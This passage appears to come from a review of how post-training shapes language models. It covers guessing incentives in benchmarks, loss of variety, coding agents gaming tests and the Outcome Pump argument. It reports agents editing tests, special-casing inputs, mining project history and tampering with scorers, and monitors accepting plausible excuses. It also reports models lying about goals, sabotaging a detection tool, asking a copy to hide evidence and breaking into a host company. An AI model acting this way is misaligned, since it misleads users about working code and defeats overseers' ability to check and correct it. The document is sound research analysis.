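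A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, a guess scores $p - (1-p)L$ points on average. With a penalty of 3, the guess at 10% confidence scores an average of $0.1 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.6$ points, so saying "I don't know" is much better. The table gives the average score for guessing at other levels of confidence.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
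|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Guessing raises the expected score only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains some false statements.

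Benchmarks aren't training objectives, so the argument also has to explain how they influence training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, their training methods and the models they release. A method that makes a model more honest but lowers its headline score is then less likely to be kept. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies make decisions, and neither paper measures how often a company has rejected a more honest model for this reason.

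Calibration in predicting text is different from calibration in deciding when to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that never made false statements would have to be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than that phrase appears in the text it learned from. Some loss of the original calibration is therefore desirable. They instead want *behavioural calibration*, where a model answers when its chance of being right is high enough for the stakes and otherwise abstains.

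### How recent models and benchmarks treat abstention

Ranking language models by accuracy can put a less reliable model first. On SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but Kalai and colleagues report that its accuracy is slightly lower.

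They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. The instructions might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. Without such a statement, the model has to infer how cautious to be. With it, the same model can take risks in a quiz and be careful about the load limit of a lift.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the method raised every model's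 score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Without this check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, although the instructions explained the scoring. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. SimpleQA contains many obscure questions, such as one about the term of a nineteenth-century Mexican vice president, so the models may be less overconfident about everyday subjects.

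OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research for a general audience, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can always abstain. This is true, but it leaves open how many useful answers a model would have to give up.

### Training with a different reward

If models guess because guessing is rewarded, changing the reward should make them guess less. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a test of this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It was therefore right on about 18% of all the questions and wrong on about 27%. It mostly abstained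 where it would otherwise have been wrong, so it must have had some information about its own reliability that it hadn't been using.

A model could get full marks under this reward by always saying "I don't know". The trained model didn't go that far, presumably because of another part of its training, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. A safer reward gives less for abstaining than for a correct answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

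These experiments show that a reward can teach a model to abstain, but they don't prove that ordinary post-training taught it to bluff. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for that effect in invented references, which a reward based on appearances might encourage because they look as good as real ones to anyone who doesn't check them. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. Asking for citations sharply increased invented ones in the post-trained models but not in most of the base models, and asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect.

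That looks like a model that has learned to appear well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting the data, that the rise would be larger on questions where a model had the most incentive to invent a source, and it wasn't. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows an instruction to give sources will produce something that looks like a source, whether or not it can recall a real one. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model with different rewards, which this study did not do.

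### Success at one attempt and at many

The calculation with answers A and B also predicts a loss of variety. A base model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, while a model trained only for reward always answers A. The trained model is right more often, 60% of the time on average instead of 52%, but it will fail on the questions where B is right no matter how many times it tries.

Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

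$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Given ten problems, a base model might solve each one 5% of the time, while a trained model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
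| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training has made the model more than ten times as good for someone who wants an answer at the first attempt, but the base model is better for someone who can run a model a hundred times and check the results automatically. An objective that counts the average success of single attempts doesn't reward occasionally solving the last four problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

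Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program gives 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. There is no reward model to exploit, so the trained models should have avoided the problems of a chatbot trained on approval.

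The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. Similar crossovers appeared in programming and in problems with pictures, although most of those comparisons started from models that already had some post-training. In one training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell steadily.

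Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason. On one mathematics competition, almost every problem the trained model ever solved was one the base model sometimes solved too. The base model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. However, they compared these probabilities on only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, which is too little evidence for the claim that the base model already contained all of the trained model's reasoning.

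Pass@k may overstate a base model's ability, because over hundreds of attempts the model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the competition problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out an unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Counting only solutions with sound reasoning would therefore have lowered both models' results by similar amounts here. These samples are small, though, and lucky answers could matter more on other tests. Luck is less likely to explain the programming results, because a program that passes every test is hard to write by accident.

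In these experiments, more training made the narrowing worse. Letting the model try each problem 32 times during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook it. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a much larger scale would do better. They tested models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, using methods that were public by early 2025, so their results may not apply to the largest current models.

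They also found that *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, does extend what a model can solve. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This improved results at both 1 and 256 attempts in tests with Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because the teacher supplies the new ideas, the result doesn't refute the claim that rewarding only correct answers tends to narrow a model's range.

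Newer papers describe narrowing as a common result of the usual methods, not a limit of reinforcement learning in general. *PRISM* (2026) lists several attempts to prevent narrowing, such as extra rewards for rare answers, rewards for answers that differ in meaning, and bonuses for trying things the model has seldom tried. All of them add variety to the objective instead of relying on it to survive training unrewarded. Researchers have not settled how much a model can discover from rewards alone if it trains for long enough.

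### Sameness in open-ended answers

Many requests have no single right answer. A writer who asks for ten story ideas, for example, wants ten different ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models, even those from different companies, give strikingly similar answers to such requests, and that this could harm human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, the models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into two groups.

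Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the finding that the metaphors about time fall into two groups, and disagreed. They sorted the metaphors by what each one compares time to and also tried several statistical methods, but none of these approaches produced the two groups. They also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor about time resembles a recipe, even if two very original people wrote them. With a stricter baseline, much of the effect disappeared, but some remained. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

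There is a plausible reason why post-training would make answers more alike. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency called *typicality bias*. A reward model trained on their choices will then give a small bonus to answers that the base model already finds likely. Suppose this bonus is $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$. Putting it into the formula for the optimised chatbot gives

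$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\lambda}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 3. If the base model told three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the chatbot would tell them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

In this example, the rarer jokes become less likely, but they don't disappear. Taking the cube root of the probabilities and rescaling them would restore the original mixture. Developers can do something similar one word at a time with a setting called the *temperature*, which makes unlikely words more or less likely. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. So for difficult reasoning, a uniform sharpening of the old probabilities doesn't explain the whole change.

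### Whether prompting brings the variety back

*Verbalized Sampling* is a prompt that recovers answers that models stop giving after post-training, which indicates that the training suppressed those answers rather than erasing them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical one, but the model can't fulfill a request for five by repeating that joke.

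The probabilities may not be the important part of this method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all possible answers, on simple questions with many valid answers. Within the first 100 answers, the plain request covered 92% of the possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% with Llama and 78% with GPT-4o. A reworded version did slightly better than the plain request with Llama (94%) but still worse with GPT-4o (87%). Post-trained models can evidently still produce most of the answers to questions of this kind when users ask for a list.

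*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that changing how people use the models would not be enough and that developers needed to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of answers to open-ended requests, which counts against that conclusion. But a higher diversity score doesn't show that the model has recovered the base model's range. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them and may produce variety by making the later ones strange. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much diversity means random and unhelpful answers.

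A better test would give the same requests to a base model and its post-trained version, then check whether prompting can get the post-trained model to produce the good answers that only the base model gives unprompted. For lists of simple answers, prompting would probably recover nearly all of them. The result is harder to predict for mathematics, where asking for ten different approaches helps only if the model can still carry out the one that works.

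## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

In the mathematics experiments, a program could compare a model's answer with the known one, but most programming work doesn't allow that. If someone asks a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug in a large program, many fixes would be acceptable, and nobody can list everything the program should do. Developers therefore score the agent by running tests, which it can sometimes pass without fixing anything.

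### Why the reward is a test suite

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. For a function that recognises prime numbers, one test might check that it returns "true" for 7. A test suite is a collection of tests.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers turn tests into a reward. They find a bug that the programmers of an open-source project have already fixed, then give the agent the code from before the fix and a description of the bug. They withhold a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and the agent earns the reward if its version passes them. Nobody has to judge the result, so training can use a great many of these tasks.

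The tests are still a proxy for what a user wants from a program, and a few dozen of them leave out most of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes such checkers as a compressed version of the real objective. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents now write more code than any developer can review, so the test suite may be the only check on that code.

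A common training method has the model attempt each task several times, then makes attempts like those that scored above the average more likely and attempts like those below it less likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. One solves it, three pass the tests through a loophole, and twelve fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Because three attempts used the loophole and only one solved the task, the loophole gets three times as much total reinforcement as the real solution.

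On an easy task that all 16 attempts solve, the average is 1, so no attempt gets a push. In this example, the model learns the loophole only where honest attempts often fail. The worst case is a faulty test that no honest attempt can pass, because every push in favour of passing goes to attempts that use the loophole.

### How an agent can pass without solving

A coding agent can interfere with the check by editing or deleting a test, ending the program early in a way that counts as success, or altering the software that computes the score. It can also write code that works only on the tests, by recognising their inputs and returning the expected results. Or it can look for the answer instead of working it out, for example by finding the original programmers' fix in project history that the developers forgot to remove.

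Code that recognises the test inputs is much like an image classifier's shortcut. Deleting a test is closer to what the boat did in CoastRunners, because the agent gives up a working check, which the user values, for a higher score.

### What METR found in 2025

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, described several such cases in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Some of its tasks came from RE-Bench, where an agent tries to get the best score it can on a machine learning problem, for example by making a program run faster. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites one of the more sophisticated cases, in which a model tampered with the clock that the scoring software relied on.

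OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in about 30% of its attempts on RE-Bench but in fewer than 1% on METR's larger set of general software tasks. METR thought the difference was partly because agents could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. The overall rate depends heavily on which tasks are tested.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. When METR asked o3 whether this behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered "no" all ten times. Telling it not to cheat, or to use the intended method, made little difference. But a model that can answer the question correctly when asked may not have considered it while working.

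In a course project published by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, a participant spent a week reproducing the result on one RE-Bench task. The task was to speed up a training program, and o3 gamed the score in all ten runs. Telling the agent that it had to train a model and could not copy an existing one didn't help. Adding the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced the gaming to three runs in ten.

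A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs. But another language model classified the runs as honest or not, and a threat of disqualification may lead an agent to hide what it does. The participant called the threat effective but brittle, and didn't claim to know why it worked when a clearer instruction had failed.

### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an odd solution is gaming or just a bad idea. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by using tests that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model change the tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. If the description asks for a function that recognises primes, for instance, a changed test might require it to return "false" for 7. The researchers told agents to follow the description and leave the tests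 alone, so an agent could pass only by violating the description or changing the tests.

In the "one-off" version, the team changed the expected result of a single test. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that required a different result from an existing test on the same input. They made both versions of 349 software repair tasks from SWE-bench and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench.

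GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The difference makes sense because a program can satisfy one wrong test by treating its input as a special case, while a conflicting pair requires two different results from the same input. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

The table shows how two changes affected the pass rate (%) on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. In the last column, the agent was also given a way to do so, by submitting a fixed phrase that asks for human help and ends the run.

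| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 54 | 9 |
| o3 | – | 49 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 | much smaller drop |

Agents without a way to stop had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, and after each submission they saw which tests had failed. Some of the gaming may therefore have happened because they had no other option. That explanation fits the OpenAI models fairly well but not Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly still passed the tests when it could stop.

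The prompt's wording mattered far more on the short problems. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. With that prompt, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. They still did so when Zhong and colleagues removed the request to pass the tests, so they were evidently not just following that instruction. The strictest prompt lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. None of these prompts significantly changed performance on the original problems, so a stricter prompt seems to have little downside for tasks like these.

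Restricting access to the tests also helped. When agents couldn't see the tests, they almost never passed the impossible ones, but they also did worse on ordinary tasks. Read-only access preserved their ordinary performance. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from writing special cases, and GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

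More capable models generally gamed the tests at higher rates, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these rates come from tasks where agents could not pass the tests honestly, so they are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work, where most tests are correct.

### Whether a monitor can spot it

A developer can have a second language model read an agent's work and flag suspicious solutions. Zhong and colleagues tried this with two Claude models. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

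In some of the cases the monitor missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. One task was to replace the outdated names of two settings in a database program with new ones, but the changed test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed and justified it as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this, as a human reviewer in a hurry might have. It is unclear whether the agent made up the excuse to get past the test or was confused about the task.

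Detection is easier when researchers know which trick to look for. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an automatic rule searched submissions for two known tricks. The researchers read 400 of the submissions it flagged, and all were genuine cases. The rule therefore raises few false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many cases it misses.

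### Measurements from 2026

Tasks with contradictory tests are artificial. Gui instead gave recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, 20 difficult tasks that had honest solutions. The tasks came from three large open-source projects, one of them the Linux kernel, and each model tried each task three times. Gui blocked internet access and removed every trace of the later fixes from each project's history, so the agents could not look up the answers.

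Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The agents usually began with an honest attempt and started searching the project's history when they got stuck. Some then searched deeper parts of the stored history, followed by the rest of the computer. Some recognised that they were in a test environment and continued.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training. Developers usually build a training task by copying a whole project and reverting it to an earlier date. If they do this carelessly, the copy still contains the later fix, and an agent that finds it passes the tests without understanding the bug. This explanation is plausible and fits the numbers from the 16 attempts, but it remains a conjecture because Gui didn't compare a model trained on tasks that contained the fix with one trained on tasks that didn't.

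The count of attempts may also be somewhat too high. Gui treats searching outside the project as the most serious kind of violation, and that category includes looking through the computer's installed libraries. Programmers often do this for honest reasons, such as checking which version of a library is installed.

Gui found that attempts to game the tests were rare on easy problems and more common on hard ones, whereas Zhong and colleagues found the most gaming on tasks whose original versions were easy. The results are compatible because the easy tasks in ImpossibleBench had been made impossible. In Gui's tasks, an agent that could solve the problem honestly had no reason to look for another way to pass. When an honest solution is impossible, an agent needs less time to understand a simple program and find a way round its tests than it would for a complex one.

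Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between passing tests and meeting the description. They wrote 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a data format to a whole operating system kernel, each with two sets of tests. The agent could see the first set, which checked features one at a time. It could not see the second set, which checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting, grouping and joining tables separately, while a hidden test might ask for all three in one query. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares of tests passed, the gap is

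$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how it could revise its work. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

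Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent, asked to write a compiler, clearly did game the tests by producing 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and makes mistakes connecting them would also have a gap, as would many human programmers. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that many of these failures came from lack of skill.

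This may also explain why ImpossibleBench showed the opposite trend, with more capable models generally gaming more. A model often needs ingenuity to pass a contradictory test, but not to fail a test of combined features. In either case, the user can get a clean test report for a program that doesn't work.

### From gaming tests to sabotage

Gaming tests produces bad code and misleading scores. Learning to do it can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to game the reward, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that could be gamed in those ways.

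The model learned to game the tests, as expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' values. In one example, when asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it should conceal its aim of hacking into Anthropic's servers, then wrote what it called a plausible lie about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

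The reward depended only on whether the tests passed, so it didn't favour any of this. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many others. It first became known when models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One interpretation, mentioned in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), is that such training changes the character the model plays. In the text a model learns from, people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others, so reinforcing the cheating may reinforce the rest.

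Training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. Such a model is hard to detect because most people who check a chatbot do so by talking to it.

### Permission as a remedy

Developers can't find every loophole in advance, so Anthropic also tried changing what the training prompt said about using one. Some versions strictly warned the model against gaming the tests, and others said it was acceptable. The strict warnings led to much more misconduct in other situations, and the permission led to much less. Giving the model this permission during training is called *inoculation prompting*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses it when training Claude, as a safeguard in case the model finds loopholes that nobody has noticed.

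If the prompt forbids gaming but gaming earns reward, training rewards the model for disobeying. Permitting gaming in the prompt makes the same code count as following instructions, so the model is less likely to generalise from it to deceit and sabotage. The permission limits what else the model learns from gaming, but it doesn't stop the gaming and may speed it up.

Permitting gaming during training also serves a different purpose from permitting it during use. Zhong and colleagues found that strict instructions reduced gaming by already trained models. Anthropic's strict warnings failed during training because the model kept being rewarded for the gaming they warned against. A developer could therefore reasonably permit gaming in training and forbid it afterwards.

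### How well the result holds up

The study shows what can follow once a model has learned to game its reward, but not how often that happens in normal training. Anthropic told the model beforehand about the loopholes and used tasks where they worked. Attempts by others to reproduce the results have had mixed success.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found much the same effects with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by gaming them. To measure misconduct, they averaged scores from several evaluations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to game the tests scored clearly worse on this measure. Models trained with a permissive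 prompt also gamed the tests, but they scored about as well as models that had never learned to.

They also tested whether training could give a model this permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking when questioned and defended it in debates. But when it learned to game tests without a permissive prompt, it scored even worse than models trained without the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

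So a model can output statements that gaming is acceptable and still generalise from gaming as if it were unacceptable. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad conduct. Documents that linked reward hacking to a new and unrelated ethical view did influence what the model learned later.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less success with inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they reproduced some of the spread to other misconduct, but the models they trained with a prompt that asked for hacks had the highest average rate of misconduct, the reverse of Anthropic's result. In the comments on their post, a reader pointed out that the rates were low on every test but one and the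 error bars were fairly wide, and the person who replied agreed that this made it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

Inoculation may also hide the problem from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on bad examples, such as insecure code, with a prompt that excused them. The models then behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the one from training. This sometimes happened even when the new prompt had the opposite meaning, so a warning against misconduct could cause it.

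Other remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model then gave almost no bad answers to standard questions, but it gave bad answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the reply in a format that resembled code. Similarly, the model in Anthropic's study behaved well in conversation but not in programming.

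These experiments taught models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons in writing first. When Dubiński and colleagues added either feature to their training, the hidden misconduct became less common but did not disappear. In related experiments with inoculation prompts, Anthropic found that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the prompts' protection.

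### What gaming does to measurements

Gaming also makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, judged by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model exploits a loophole or breaks the rules.

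In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
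|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

No way of scoring attempts that involve cheating is clearly right. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It solves the task honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 40% if those attempts are left out. Without cheating, its rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%, because nobody knows how the five attempts would have gone otherwise.

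Leaving them out assumes that those five would have gone like the rest. That is doubtful if agents tend to cheat when they are stuck, as they did in Gui's tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide. The highest figure is an extrapolation far beyond the length of the tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR states that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

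METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. A later model that cheated much less might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

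During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

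## Whether a system that understands the wish will still grant the literal one

When METR asked o3 whether users wanted it to game its score, the model correctly answered that they did not, but it often gamed the score anyway. People had argued for years about whether a very capable machine could understand what its makers wanted and still do something else. Some thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would work out what its makers meant, and would therefore do it. Others replied that working out what people mean doesn't make a machine act on it.

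### The size of an unstated wish

Much of the argument goes back to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2007. In its example, someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their mother is inside. They have an Outcome Pump, which can't understand English, so they hold up a photograph of her and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

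The Pump works by resetting time. Suppose outcome $i$ would ordinarily happen with probability $p_i$, and the Pump resets time with probability $r_i$ whenever it does. The probability that $i$ is the outcome that finally stands is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i\,(1 - r_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,(1 - r_j)}$$

If the Pump resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin ends up as tails 99% of the time. The formula for a chatbot optimised against a reward model has the same structure, since it also multiplies each answer's ordinary probability by a factor that rises with the answer's score.

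The outcome therefore depends heavily on how hard the Pump optimises. Suppose a firefighter's rescue would ordinarily have a probability of 1 in 100 and move the mother 30 metres, while an explosion would have a probability of 1 in 100,000 and throw her 60 metres. If every 15 metres makes an outcome ten times as likely to stand, the rescue is still ten times as likely as the explosion. If the Pump optimises harder, so that every 5 metres has that effect, the explosion is a thousand times as likely as the rescue.

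Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because the mother may then fall from a window and break her neck. The user wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but not another person. The Pump has a regret button and avoids outcomes in which the user presses it. This rule is still satisfied if a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

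Yudkowsky argues that people can't list all these conditions in advance, partly because the plans they would find horrible never occur to them. He measures the size of the full wish by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements. That length is finite but not small, and he concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The argument is most convincing for a very powerful Pump. In the firefighter example, the weaker setting favoured the rescue without any of these extra conditions.

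In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as a prediction that AI systems would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay was about how much information those values contain, which matters because developers have to get a machine to pursue them.

### The objection that a clever machine would know

Some readers thought the Pump was a poor guide to AI because it understands nothing. They argued that a machine able to outwit people would surely know that someone who asks for paper clips doesn't want anyone killed to make them. Its designers could then tell it to make paper clips in the way they mean.

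In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacks a scenario in which a superintelligent machine, programmed to maximise human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He quotes Bill Hibbard, who had objected in 2006 to a similar story in which a machine trained to recognise smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

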